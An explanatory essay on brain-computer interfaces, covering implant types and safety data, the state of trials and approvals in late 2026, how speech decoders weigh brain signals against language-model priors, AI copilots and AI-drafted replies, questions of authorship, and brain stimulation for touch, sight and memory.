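# Linking human brains to AI, and the risks of depending on one central AI network

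## What brain-computer interfaces are and how far they have come

A brain-computer interface connects the brain to a computer by measuring brain activity or stimulating the brain. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua, in *China issues world's first medical-device standard for AI-powered brain-computer interfaces* (2026), describes the usual arrangement as direct communication between a brain and an outside device, in which sensors capture neural signals, software decodes the intention behind them, and the device acts on it. Most of these systems serve people with paralysis. A broken neck, a stroke or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles) cuts the path from brain to body, but the brain often still produces commands that a computer can detect and carry out. The first long-term implant dates from 1998, according to *Motor Cortex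 Coverage Predicts Signal Strength of a Stentrode Endovascular Brain-Computer Interface*, a study of electrodes placed in a blood vessel.

Engineers call recording brain activity "reading" and changing it by stimulation "writing". An implant that reads can let someone move a cursor by imagining a hand movement. An auditory brainstem implant writes by turning sound into electrical pulses in the brainstem, for people whose auditory nerve does not work. China's medical regulator approved one on 20 October 2026, as People's Daily Online reported in *中国初の埋め込み型聴覚神経インターフェース製品が正式承認* (2026).

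Some devices both read and stimulate the brain in a closed loop, computing a response and delivering it without waiting for a person to decide. The NeuroPace RNS, an American epilepsy implant, detects abnormal activity and responds with an electrical pulse. Paradromics, which has its own reading implant in trials, would not call this a brain-computer interface. In *China's Recent Developments and What They Mean for the U.S*, the company reserves the term for devices that decode what a person intends. The distinction has some merit, since an epilepsy implant takes no instructions from its owner. But the narrow definition leaves out stimulation, which is half of what a full link between a brain and an AI system would have to do.

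### Ways to reach the brain

How much a system can read from the brain depends mostly on how close its electrodes are to the neurons. A neuron signals with a brief electrical pulse that fades within a fraction of a millimetre. An electrode placed among neurons can therefore pick out single cells, while one on the surface of the brain picks up the summed activity of thousands. Both require surgery. An electrode on the scalp does not, but it records a blurred signal from a much larger area, through bone and skin.

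The best-known device for recording inside the cortex, the brain's outer layer, is the NeuroPort, an array of 96 tiny electrodes. The clinical review *Brain-computer interface* dates its first use in a patient to 2004. Four people received it in the pilot trial of BrainGate, an American research programme, and used it to control devices such as a cursor and a robotic brace. Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016, uses flexible threads instead. In *The Merge*, the journalist Ashlee Vance describes how, in January 2024, a surgeon removed a circular piece of skull from the company's first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, and a robot sewed the threads into his motor cortex, the region that controls movement. Recordings from inside the cortex are the most detailed available, but the signal tends to weaken as scar tissue forms around the electrodes.

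Electrodes can also lie on the brain's surface, above or below the dura, the tough membrane that covers it. They do not penetrate brain tissue, but surgeons must still go through the skull to place them. *Motor Cortex Coverage* classes this as open-brain surgery. *Emerging Neural Recording and Neurostimulation Technologies Based on Brain–Computer Interface*, another clinical review, describes surgeons working through small drilled holes, so the surgical burden presumably depends on the size of the array.

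Synchron, an American company, makes an implant called the Stentrode that doesn't require opening the skull. It is a stent, an expanding mesh tube, carrying 16 electrodes. Doctors guide it through the blood vessels to a large vein beside the motor cortex, where it stays. A lead runs down through the jugular vein to a receiver under the skin below the collarbone, and the receiver transmits to outside devices. The Stentrode records limited detail because it has few electrodes and a vessel wall separates them from the cortex. The strength of the signal also depends on how much of the motor cortex the stent covers.

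Electroencephalography (EEG) caps record brain activity from the scalp, so they need no surgery, but they take a long time to set up and capture little detail.

Ultrasound is a newer method. In its usual form it tracks blood flow in small vessels rather than electrical pulses. Blood flow rises where neurons are active, so the measurement is indirect and lags behind the activity. But ultrasound reaches deeper than electrodes, which in current interfaces record at most a few millimetres into the brain. It can image many centimetres down at a resolution of about a hundred microns, according to Sumner Norman, a neuroscientist quoted in Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*. A cube of cortex a hundred microns wide holds a few dozen neurons, so ultrasound is very detailed for whole-brain imaging but coarser than an electrode that records a single cell. Bone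 distorts ultrasound, which makes it hard to read the brain through an intact skull, but the start-up Bridge Neurotech plans to try. Constantin (2026), in *‘The pieces are finally in place’*, reports that it raised $13.5 million in October 2026 to read the brain without surgery, using chips licensed from the ultrasound company Butterfly Network.

The review *Advancing stroke rehabilitation* reports about 5.6 device-related adverse events per 1,000 days of use, 0.49 of them serious, based on more than 12,000 days with BrainGate and similar implants. For one person, that is about two events a year, mostly skin irritation, and a serious one every five or six years. The review lists no deaths, permanent disabilities or infections inside the skull. For electrodes placed on the surface of the brain, it gives a 1–3% risk of infection and up to a 4% risk of symptomatic bleeding. Caps worn on the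 scalp cause mild headaches and fatigue.

These numbers are reassuring for someone who cannot move, but they are based on little data. The 12,000 days amount to about 33 years of use in total, and patients with a single model of pacemaker would often supply more than that in a month. Xing, Zhang and Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, point out that the groups studied are small and sometimes overlap, that long-term surveillance is incomplete, and that little is known from devices that have been removed.

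### Where things stand in December 2026

On 25 November 2026 Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved LINK, which the company calls the first pivotal trial of an implantable brain-computer interface in the United States. A pivotal trial is a late-stage study that a company uses to support its request to sell a device. The announcement, quoted by Silverman in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, says that people with ALS may be eligible and that the trial builds on work with "30+ participants". It does not say how many people will be enrolled or how long the study will last. The news site AiSeek, in *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (2026), adds that researchers will follow participants for 24 months after surgery and test both their control of digital devices and the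 implant's safety. The FDA has approved only the trial, and the implant remains investigational.

Neuralink had seven users in June 2025, far fewer than Blackrock Neurotech, the maker of the NeuroPort, according to Neurotech Reports (2025). By 28 January 2026, Neuralink had 21 participants, according to a post quoted in IBTimes UK's *Musk Announces Neuralink With 3X Capability*. Seven people had their operations at one London hospital between October and December 2025, according to UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*. The first three participants used their implants for more than 4,900 hours over a combined total of about 670 days, or about seven hours a day each, according to ALS News Today's *1st ALS patient to get Neuralink brain implant finds new voice*.

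Other developers are at various stages. Most of the American entries below come from Paradromics, which competes with the companies it describes.

| Developer | Device | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Neuralink (US) | Threads in the cortex | More than 30 participants; FDA approval for a pivotal trial, November 2026 |
| BrainGate (US universities) | Arrays in the cortex | Research trials under FDA permission since 2009; still enrolling |
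| Paradromics (US) | Array in the cortex, aimed at restoring speech | FDA approval for a feasibility study, November 2025; recruiting since February 2026 |
| Precision Neuroscience (US) | 1,024 electrodes on the surface | FDA clearance in April 2025, but not for long-term implantation; tests in 37 patients |
| Synchron (US) | 16 electrodes in a vein | Six-patient, 12-month study complete; another feasibility study under way |
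| Neuracle (China) | Eight contacts above the dura | Approval for sale, March 2026 |
| NeuroXess (China) | Flexible electrodes below the dura | Fast-track review since July 2026; no approval yet |

China's regulator approved Neuracle's implant, NEO, in March 2026. Platt (2026), in *Government Strategy Is Shaping the Global Brain-Computer Interface Race*, calls it the first invasive motor interface anywhere cleared for routine use outside a trial. The coin-sized device sits under the skull, reads the motor cortex and drives an air-powered glove, so that people with spinal cord injuries in the neck can grasp things. Surgeons implanted NEO in 36 people in the trials that supported the approval, and Paradromics reports no serious adverse events from the device.

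Fudan University reports in *World’s First BCI for Hand Movement Approved in China* (2026) that hand grasp improved in all 32 patients in the main trial. The university's hospital led the trial, so this is the investigators' own account. One patient, a 40-year-old man named Dong, could still write his name after his implant was removed, steadying his right hand with his left. He had also trained for at least six hours a day, so it is hard to know how much the implant added. Still, his case suggests that some patients may need an implant only temporarily, while they recover.

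NEO is approved but not yet widely available. China's health insurance authority gave it a billing code within 48 hours of approval, but Paradromics puts the whole procedure at ¥300,000 to ¥500,000 (roughly $41,000 to $69,000) and says government insurance does not yet pay for the device. The regulator has also been adding rules. Xinhua reports a standard for the EEG data that developers use to train AI in medical interfaces, issued in September 2026 and due to take effect a year later. Qi (2026), in *China’s first subdural flexible implantable BCI gains fast-track approval pathway*, mentions guidance from June on how to classify implants.

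### Merge Labs

These companies are all making medical devices, but Merge Labs, a research company announced in January 2026, eventually wants to make something for everybody. It raised $252 million in its first funding round from OpenAI, Bain Capital, the games entrepreneur Gabe Newell and others, according to Core Memory. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes the mission as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence" and lists OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a co-founder "in a personal capacity". The scientific founders are Norman, Tyson Aflalo and Mikhail Shapiro, a Caltech engineer whose laboratory developed much of the early technology.

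Ultrasound alone gives a weak and indirect signal, so Merge wants to give neurons proteins that change with the cell's activity in a way ultrasound can detect. Norman calls them "molecular reporters". Biologists already use proteins in animals that glow when a neuron fires, but sound travels farther through tissue than light. Ultrasound can also alter brain activity, so the same approach might eventually write to the brain as well as read from it. An early device might sit on top of the dura, and a later one might sit outside the head.

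Very little of this exists in usable form. The founders have not said how they would get the proteins into the brain. Core Memory guesses that they would use gene therapy, but notes that no current gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain and that a dose for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. The hardware needs breakthroughs too. Alex Blania, another co-founder, says that many questions remain open, that "there's still a lot of scientific risk" and that the work will probably take many years. He also says that the founders surveyed the field before starting and concluded that no existing approach would lead to what they wanted. He is not neutral, since he is raising money for a new approach, but he is conceding that today's implants are not early versions of the merge.

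### Three degrees of integration

People in Silicon Valley use "the merge" for the point at which people and AI systems are joined closely enough to act as one mind. The term is also applied to much simpler technology. Vance writes that Arbaugh would have AI "fused right into his brain", but Arbaugh's device reads his motor cortex and moves a cursor, replacing a stick he held in his mouth. AI may well help decode the signal, but he does the thinking. It helps to separate three degrees of integration.

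In replacement, a device stands in for a lost function, such as moving a cursor, grasping a cup or speaking. Dozens of trial participants have used such devices, and one product, for hand grasp, is on sale.

A consultation device puts questions to an AI system for its user and returns answers, suggestions or finished sentences. Replacement devices already allow a loose form of this, because anyone who can steer a cursor can open a chatbot. A closer form builds the AI system into the interface. Synchron announced such a feature in 2024, in which an OpenAI model drafts replies and the user picks one. OpenAI expects to go further with Merge, and describes "AI operating systems" that interpret intent from limited and noisy signals. The more such software fills in, the harder it becomes to tell whether a sentence is the user's or the software's.

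Joint thinking is a healthy person reasoning with an AI system through a link that carries thoughts in both directions. Nobody has built this, and none of the trials described above tests it. Norman argues that "restoration and augmentation live on a continuum", since the technology that restores a lost function can later create a new one. That seems right for the hardware, but the evidence from restoration is harder to apply to augmentation. Decoding an intended hand movement from a brain region that commands movement does little to show whether anyone could decode a half-formed argument. A risk of bleeding that is worth taking for a person who cannot speak is also harder to justify for someone who can.

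### Dependence, lock-in and a central network

A person depends on a system if losing it would leave them worse off than before they began to use it, or unable to do something they need to do. The second condition matters for implants. If Arbaugh's device failed, he could perhaps go back to the mouth stick and be no worse off than in 2023, but he could no longer do things he now does every day. Xing and colleagues list both wound complications and the loss of functions on which participants may depend among the safety problems of implants.

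Lock-in occurs when leaving a system is so difficult or expensive that users stay even when they would prefer another. People can depend on a product without being locked in. Someone who needs glasses, for example, can buy them from any seller. But someone with electrode threads in the cortex who would prefer a rival's stent in a vein needs another operation, and possibly two.

A central AI network is one AI system, run by one operator, through which many people's signals, words or decisions pass. No implant maker runs one today, and only a few dozen people use implants to move cursors. The closest equivalents are AI services that people use through screens. OpenAI alone reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. A central network could therefore form long before healthy people have implants, and evidence from ordinary AI use is relevant to what an implanted version might do.

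## How AI turns brain signals into words and actions

AI can do anywhere from a small part to most of the work in a brain-computer interface. Some systems use it to identify the sounds a person is trying to make, while others use it to finish the person's movements or write their replies. This section starts with speech implants because researchers have described them in enough detail to follow a sentence from the brain to the screen.

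### From an attempted sentence to text

The fullest record comes from a man with ALS whom researchers call T15. He was 45 when he joined the BrainGate trial in 2023. He could still move his eyes and had limited movement in his neck, but only expert interpreters could understand his speech. Surgeons placed four 64-electrode arrays in the part of his motor cortex that controls speech. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports that he then used the implant at home for more than 3,800 hours.

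Suppose he tries to say "the hearse is here". His muscles can't produce clear words, but neurons in his motor cortex still fire in the patterns that would move his lips, tongue, jaw and larynx. The system measures the voltage at each electrode 30,000 times a second. It counts how often the voltage crosses a threshold, which usually means that a nearby neuron has fired, and measures the signal's strength in the frequency band where pulses from firing neurons appear. Software groups both measurements into 20-millisecond bins, so 256 electrodes produce 512 numbers per bin.

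A neural network converts these numbers into probabilities of phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language. Every 80 milliseconds it gives a probability to each of 39 English phonemes, to silence, and to a "blank" that stands for no new sound. T15 produces no clear speech to compare with the recording, so nobody knows exactly when he attempts each sound. The blank lets the network learn from whole sentences without anyone marking where each sound begins. The network trains on sentences that T15 copied from a screen and on sentences from daily life that he marked as correct. Brain recordings also shift from day to day, so the software keeps retraining the network in the background while he talks.

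At this stage the system decodes attempted movement rather than meaning. In *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (2023), Willett, Kunz and colleagues worked with T12, a woman with ALS, and found that her decoder tended to confuse sounds that the mouth makes in similar ways. They also recorded from part of Broca's area, a region long associated with producing speech, and found almost no information there about the words she was attempting. Decoding inner speech, which involves no attempt to move, is a separate and harder problem.

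"Hearse" and "horse" differ only in their vowel sound, so the network may give both a substantial probability.

Language models then turn the sounds into words from a vocabulary of more than 125,000. While T15 is talking, an n-gram model, which estimates how likely a word is from the few words before it, tracks the best candidate sentences. The leading candidate appears on his screen word by word. When he stops, the software decodes the whole utterance again with a larger n-gram model, and a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) rescores the candidates. This typically takes about 1.8 seconds, or five seconds for sentences of 20 words or more, and can change the sentence on his screen. He can then correct it, rate its accuracy and have a synthetic copy of his old voice read it aloud.

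### How the language prior chooses between words

The decoder combines two kinds of evidence. It chooses the words w that maximise

log P(signal | w) + k log P(w)

P(signal | w) measures how well the brain signal fits those words. P(w) is the language prior, the decoder's estimate of how likely the words are before it uses the signal. k sets how much weight the prior gets. At k = 0 the decoder ignores the prior, and at k = 1 the formula is Bayes' rule, the standard way of updating a prior estimate on new evidence. The network actually supplies the probability of sounds given the signal, which decoders use as a stand-in for P(signal | w).

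Suppose the signal fits "hearse" better than "horse", by 0.6 to 0.4. The prior is 0.001 for "hearse" and 0.02 for "horse", because people talk about horses far more often. With k = 1, "hearse" scores 0.6 × 0.001 = 0.0006 and "horse" scores 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008. "Horse" has 0.008 of the 0.0086 total, so the decoder outputs "horse" with about 93% confidence, even though the brain signal fit "hearse" better.

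This is usually right. If the prior is accurate for T15, he would have meant "horse" about 93 out of every hundred times his brain produced this ambiguous signal. A decoder that followed the signal alone would get most of those 93 wrong.

The remaining errors fall mostly on unusual language, such as rare names, technical terms, odd jokes and abrupt changes of subject. For the decoder to choose "hearse" in this example, the signal would have to favour it by more than twenty to one. The decoder would often get an undertaker's words wrong, at least until it learned his vocabulary. The 93% is also only as accurate as the prior, which describes what a typical speaker would mean, so it may not hold for a particular user.

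A better language model can reduce this problem as well as cause it. After "the coffin is in the", a good model would rate "hearse" far above "horse". But the model needs context to do this, and context doesn't help someone deliberately saying something unexpected.

Developers choose the weights by trial and error. *LightBeam* (2026) describes a speech decoder with separate weights for the brain signal, an n-gram model and a large language model, tuned for two sets of recordings. The brain signal got a weight of 0.6 for one set and 0.4 for the other, and both language models got higher weights. The scores may be on different scales, so it is impossible to tell from the weights alone which source had more influence. The setting that works best across thousands of test sentences may not be the best one for a particular person.

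*End-to-End Intracortical Speech Decoding from Neural Activity* (Khanday, Gonzalez-Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes a decoder, built for a participant with ALS, that used no external language model. It got 23.8% of characters wrong, and most of the mistakes involved misplaced gaps between words. *Decoding the decoder* (2026) gives examples of another system's errors when no language model rescored its output, such as "fifteen" for "fifty", "why" for "way" and "taxes" for "cases". The errors often preserved the rhythm of the sentence but changed its meaning.

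Willett and colleagues argue that good performance is "not overly reliant on a language model", because T12's network often produced sensible strings of phonemes on its own and got about 80% of phonemes right. They have a point, since no language model could guess her sentences without brain data. But their other results suggest that the language model resolves many ambiguities in the network's output. When T12 used a vocabulary of only 50 words, the network made slightly more phoneme errors than it did with 125,000 words (21.4% against 19.7%), yet the word error rate was 9.1% instead of 23.8%. The 50-word sentences were also simpler, so the comparison isn't exact. In a cleaner test, the researchers later ran the large-vocabulary recordings through an improved language model, and word errors fell from 23.8% to 17.4% with no change in the brain data.

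*Use of Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces in Pediatric Neurosurgery* raises the concern that small vocabularies and autocorrect could leave patients with little access to nuanced or colourful language. The evidence on vocabulary size is fairly reassuring. Willett and colleagues found that a small vocabulary improves accuracy, but that this gain mostly disappears by about 1,000 words, so designers have little reason to stop there. T15 has a vocabulary of 125,000 words and can spell out others letter by letter. Autocorrect's bias toward common words is harder to avoid, because the system can still replace a word in its vocabulary with a more common one nearly every time.

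Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Neurons to Conversation* that the prior may outweigh the neural evidence when a decoder targets words or meanings instead of sounds. A phoneme decoder's errors tend to sound like the intended word, so a listener can sometimes work out what happened. A decoder working from a vague signal about meaning could produce a fluent sentence with no such clue. OpenAI expects to work with noisier signals at Merge Labs, which would force a decoder to rely on the prior much more than T15's does.

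### How accurate speech decoders are

Researchers usually measure accuracy by word error rate, which *Time-Masked Transformers with Lightweight Test-Time Adaptation for Neural Speech Decoding* (2025) defines as the number of words the decoder replaced, left out or inserted, divided by the number of words in the intended sentence. Researchers normally know the intended sentence because they show it to the participant and ask them to say it.

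Accuracy has improved quickly. An earlier paper on T15, *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, reports 99.6% accuracy with a 50-word vocabulary on his first day of use, after 30 minutes of training data. The table converts its results to error rates.

| Source | Participant | Vocabulary | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willett and colleagues | T12 | 50 words | 9.1% |
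| Willett and colleagues | T12 | 125,000 words | 23.8% |
| *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* | T15 | 50 words | 0.4% on the first day |
| *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* | T15 | 125,000 words | 9.8% on the second day, later 2.5% |
| Card and colleagues | T15 | 125,000 words | 0.8% |

All of these results come from two people, T12 and T15. The field has also held two public competitions in which teams try to decode the same recordings, the first using T12's data and the second using T15's. *Brain-to-Text Benchmark '24* (2024) reports that the best entry in the first competition cut the error rate on 1,200 unseen sentences from 9.7% to 5.8%.

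Some of the leading entries rely heavily on general-purpose AI. *A cross-species neural foundation model for end-to-end speech decoding* (2025) describes an entry whose team trained ten networks on T12's recordings and had a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 pick the best of their sentences. For T15's recordings, the same team trained 29 networks and had GPT-4 merge the results, sometimes into a sentence that none of the networks had produced. Using language models this way is reasonable for winning a competition, but it adds another layer of guesswork between the brain and the text.

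Comparisons with older systems can mislead. He, Siok and Wang (2026), in *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces*, list a 2020 system with an error rate of about 3%, compared with T12's 23.8% three years later. However, the 3% is the result for the best of four participants, who were reading aloud, and the system only had to recognise new readings of 50 sentences it had already trained on. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, note that text on a screen may be a choice from a list, a transcript of exact words or a reconstruction of the rough meaning, and that each needs a different test.

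T15's results at home are more informative than benchmark results, though less impressive. He produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute. He rated 53.3% of them completely correct and fixed another 12.9% himself. A further 26.1% were mostly correct, which by his standard meant that roughly two-thirds or more of the words were right. The remaining 8% or so were wrong.

These figures are consistent with the 99.2% accuracy in the copying task because a newer network achieved that result, and most of his home use came before it. He also gradually switched from trying to voice his words to mouthing them silently, which was faster and less tiring but lowered his accuracy on copied sentences to 96.5%. At that rate, a sentence of about eleven words, his average, would be entirely correct roughly two times in three. Fatigue, long utterances and the topic also affected accuracy.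 The language prior may also have contributed, if T15's own conversation is less predictable than the prompted sentences, although Card and colleagues did not test this.

Some errors are easy to spot. A listener who heard "very decision because you will see so many jokes" would know it wasn't what T15 meant. But T15 gave the same rating, mostly correct, to "he was also creating a video game for killer whales". By his account, more than one word in that sentence was wrong, and a listener would have had no way to know. Better language models will probably produce fewer errors, but a larger share of those that remain may be this hard to detect.

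### AI copilots

The same approach works for movement, with a prior over goals instead of words. If a person steers a robotic arm towards a table with a cup on it, they probably want the cup, and software can help finish the movement.

In September 2025 Johannes Lee, Jonathan Kao and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) published a test of such an AI "copilot" in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The university's account, UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025), describes four participants, three without motor impairments and one paralysed from the waist down. They wore EEG caps instead of having implants, and the researchers tested whether AI could make up for some of the loss in signal quality.

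A neural network picked out patterns in the EEG, and a Kalman filter turned those patterns into movement. The filter is a standard method that combines each noisy new estimate with a prediction from the previous ones. A second AI system watched through a camera, inferred what the person was trying to reach and helped guide the cursor or arm. In one task, participants moved a cursor to eight targets and held it on each for at least half a second. In the other, they used a robotic arm to move four blocks to set positions on a table.

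The review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* reports that the copilot let the healthy participants hit targets 2.1 times as fast, and the paralysed participant 3.9 times as fast. He couldn't complete the arm task without the copilot, but succeeded 93% of the time with it. UCLA Samueli reports that he finished in about six and a half minutes with the copilot's help.

Eduardo Fernández, a bioengineer who was not involved in the study, says in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025) that it had one patient and no control group, and that the tasks were not designed to resemble daily life. He also thinks that this kind of help reduces mental effort without taking control away from the user. That second claim is less clear, because the patient went from being unable to do a task to succeeding 93% of the time without any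 improvement in his brain signal, so the software must have supplied much of what was missing.

He may not mind, as long as the blocks end up where he wants them. But the experiment had few plausible goals, and the review lists environments with unknown targets as a subject for future work. A kitchen has dozens of objects, and someone might want to push the cup away instead of picking it up. To test control well, researchers would ask people to pursue the goal that the copilot rates as least likely, and measure how hard they have to work to reach it.

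### A piano that seemed to play itself

Software can also act so early that the user doesn't feel responsible for the action. Nancy Smith, who had enjoyed playing the piano, lost the use of her body below the neck in a car crash in 2008. Years later she joined a trial led by Richard Andersen, a neuroscientist at Caltech. Most people with implants have electrodes only in the motor cortex, but Smith also had some in the posterior parietal cortex, a region involved in planning. When she imagined playing an on-screen keyboard, the system pressed the keys, and she could play simple tunes such as "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star".

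The piano keys seemed to her to press themselves. Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People’s Privacy?* quotes her as saying it happened "without me thinking about it". According to Andersen, the system had learned to detect her intention to play hundreds of milliseconds before she consciously tried to. On this account, the notes did come from her, but the piano played them before she was aware of deciding to play.

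Her case is one person's description of one task, but companies are finding signals that raise the same issue. Tom Oxley, chief executive of Synchron, says his researchers can detect an error signal just before a user selects the wrong option on a screen, and before the user is aware of the mistake. The work is unpublished. A device could use the signal to correct the mistake automatically, which would be faster, but it would be acting on the user's behalf without asking. Matt Angle, who runs Paradromics, describes the general choice as a dial between agency and speed. Engineers currently set one such dial, the k in the decoding formula.

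### Replies written by Grok

Bradford Smith, the third person to receive a Neuralink implant, has ALS and cannot speak. He writes by moving a cursor with his implant, which is slow for long answers, so he uses Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to suggest and draft replies. A synthetic voice cloned from old recordings of Smith can read them aloud. Scientific American reports that this lets him talk at a typical conversational speed.

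In April 2025 Smith invited questions on X, the social network that Musk also controls. In one reply, he said he was "typing this straight from my brain" and compared his cursor in the early days to a drunk mouse. Tangermann noticed in *Nonverbal Neuralink Patient Is Using Brain Implant and Grok to Generate Replies* that the reply contained several em dashes, which chatbots often use. Smith then told Antonio Regalado of *MIT Technology Review* that he had asked Grok to turn his text into full answers. Smith steered the process with his brain, but a reader can't tell whether he or Grok came up with the drunk mouse comparison.

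In another case, Smith is clear that the idea was not his. A friend asked him for gift ideas for a girlfriend who loves horses. Smith chose one of the options on his screen, which told the friend, in Smith's voice, to get her a bouquet of carrots. He thought it was creative and funny.

Eran Klein, a neurologist at the University of Washington, told the same magazine that combining AI with an interface can make communication much faster, but that there is "a trade-off between speed and accuracy". Accuracy here means how closely a reply matches what the person would have said with enough time. Grok's sentence about the carrots contained no decoding error, but how close that match has to be is still an open question.

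The stakes vary with the occasion. For a joke between friends, most people would accept words that Smith merely liked. If he were agreeing to an operation or changing his will, it would be reasonable to want words he had composed and checked himself, however long that took.

### Who the author is

When T15 tries to say a sentence and the decoder gets it right, he is the author in the ordinary sense, because he composed the sentence and the software transcribed it. The language prior's help doesn't make him much less the author, just as a speaker who mumbles is still the author when a listener uses context to understand him.

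A speech decoder can output "horse" when the user means "hearse". The user didn't choose that word, and the software has no intention of its own. Unless the user notices and corrects the error, listeners will attribute to the user something that nobody meant. The researchers He, Siok and Wang describe this as a question of "who said what", which is harder to answer when a decoder merges the predictions of 29 networks.

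Responsibility for movement is similar. A person who wants a block moved is responsible for moving it, even if an AI copilot does most of the steering. If the copilot picks the wrong block, the person's only part in the mistake is failing to stop it.

Bradford Smith's replies are different again because software writes them and he approves them. He says, "I am responsible for the content, but I used AI to draft." This is sensible, since politicians are also responsible for speeches that other people wrote, and people don't generally think they are lying about who is speaking.

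The comparison with a speechwriter has two weak points. A politician can easily change a draft they dislike, whereas Smith has to choose one of the options offered or type slowly. Audiences also know that politicians have speechwriters, but Smith's friend may not have known that the AI suggested the carrots, and the cloned voice would have made it harder to guess.

A deeper objection is that approval may itself change with use. Angle wonders whether people who hand over some control will feel that an action is not theirs, or will start to feel that it was what they wanted all along. Nita Farahany, an ethicist at Duke University, expects a chatbot that mediates all of a person's communication to have an outsized influence on what they say, and so on who they are. If she is right, a user's approval of a sentence would gradually become weaker evidence that it was their own. Neither offers data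 from implant users, and there could hardly be much because so few people use such systems. Still, it would be a mistake to treat approval as a complete test of authorship before anyone has checked.

Approving an AI's output also takes effort. In *Embracing Trustworthy Brain-Agent Collaboration as Paradigm Extension for Intelligent Assistive Technologies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) want AI agents to become active partners in brain-computer interfaces. They address the objection that users would have to watch constantly for invented output, and so end up supervising a system meant to help them. They reply that agents can state how confident they are, ask when a signal is ambiguous and learn from corrections.

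T15's experience gives the objection some support. He used the interface to correct a little over a quarter of the sentences that first came out wrong. The true share could be higher, because the correction tool wasn't available for the first 227 days and he may have cleared up other errors by repeating himself. But he was a motivated user who knew his ratings would help train the decoder, and he still left many mistakes uncorrected. People who are tired or in the middle of a conversation will presumably leave more.

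The decoder already computes separate scores for the language prior and the brain signal, so a partial remedy would be to underline words where the prior outweighed the signal, as it did with "horse", and show the alternative beside them. This would take some of the user's attention, but less than checking every word. It wouldn't help with Bradford Smith's drafts, because his brain signal selects a whole reply and contains no word-by-word version to compare with it.

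## How signals are sent into a brain and between brains

The devices described so far mostly read signals from the brain, and the methods for sending signals in are cruder. An implant can send electrical pulses through its electrodes, or a magnetic coil held against the head can induce a current in the cortex below. Both change the firing of many neurons at once, and what the person notices depends mostly on where those neurons are.

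### What stimulation can do

Stimulating the part of the cortex that handles touch can make a paralysed person feel pressure or tingling that seems to come from their own hand. Nathan Copeland, a participant in a University of Pittsburgh trial, used a robotic arm that triggered such sensations when its fingers touched something. In results from 2021, these sensations roughly halved the time he needed to pick up and move objects.

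Sight is harder. Stimulating the visual cortex makes people see spots or flashes of light called phosphenes, which researchers try to arrange into shapes. Eduardo Fernández, the bioengineer who commented on the UCLA copilot, led a team that placed 96 electrodes in the visual cortex of a blind woman. She could identify only some letters and the edges of objects.

Memory experiments try to strengthen something the brain is already doing. In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (2018), Hampson, Song and colleagues worked with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, a region that helps form new memories. While patients memorised pictures, the researchers recorded activity in two parts of the hippocampus, CA3 and CA1, which receives signals from CA3. They built a mathematical model that predicted CA1's activity from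 CA3's, then delivered the predicted pattern to CA1 as electrical pulses while the patients looked at more pictures.

*Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center, 2018) describes two memory tests in which eight patients received brain stimulation. In one, they saw a simple image, such as a block of colour, and after a short delay picked it out of four or five. Stimulation improved their performance by 37%. In the other, they tried to recognise distinctive photographs they had seen up to 75 minutes earlier, and stimulation improved their performance by 35%. These gains are relative, so a 35% improvement would take someone from 60% correct to 81%.

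The follow-ups are less encouraging. Roeder, Riley et al. (2022), in *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients*, analysed 25 patients from the same pool. Those with no history of head injury recognised 81% of pictures after stimulation designed to help, and 71% without stimulation. Patients with a serious head injury improved by about the same amount, but their recognition fell to 60% when the pulses were random or matched the wrong kind of picture. The researchers also excluded pictures of buildings, because one of their two stimulation methods always worsened memory for them. They argue that the category was badly designed because it grouped houses with bridges and arenas. That may be true, but excluding a bad result after seeing it makes the average look better.

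In a follow-up to the 2018 study, Roeder, She and colleagues (2024) tested whether stimulation could carry specific content. They derived separate patterns for animals, buildings, plants, tools and vehicles from each of 14 patients, then delivered the matching pattern while the patient looked at something from that category. Across 67 combinations of patient and category, memory improved significantly in nine and worsened in five. Overall, three patients did better and four did worse. With the wrong category's pattern, memory improved in seven combinations and worsened in nine, so the patterns were not very specific.

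Patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain did best, and five of those six improved in at least one category. But each patient saw only about six or seven pictures per category with the matching pattern. The researchers estimated the study's statistical power at about 10%, so it would detect a real effect of the expected size only about one time in ten.

Another method is to time stimulation according to brain activity. *Structural and Functional Connectivity Predict the Effects of Direct Brain Stimulation* describes stimulating the left temporal cortex when a person's brain activity suggests that they are about to fail to store a word. This improved recall without requiring anyone to know how the brain represents the word.

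No device can write a belief or a sentence into a brain. In the memory experiments, patients saw the pictures with their own eyes, and the pulses only affected how well they recognised the pictures later. The 2024 study used at most 16 stimulation channels in a structure with millions of neurons, and could not produce a pattern that reliably stood for "animal". A belief such as "my sister lives in Leeds" would be far harder to write, because nobody knows what pattern of activity stores it, and the pattern presumably differs between people.

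### How a closed loop works

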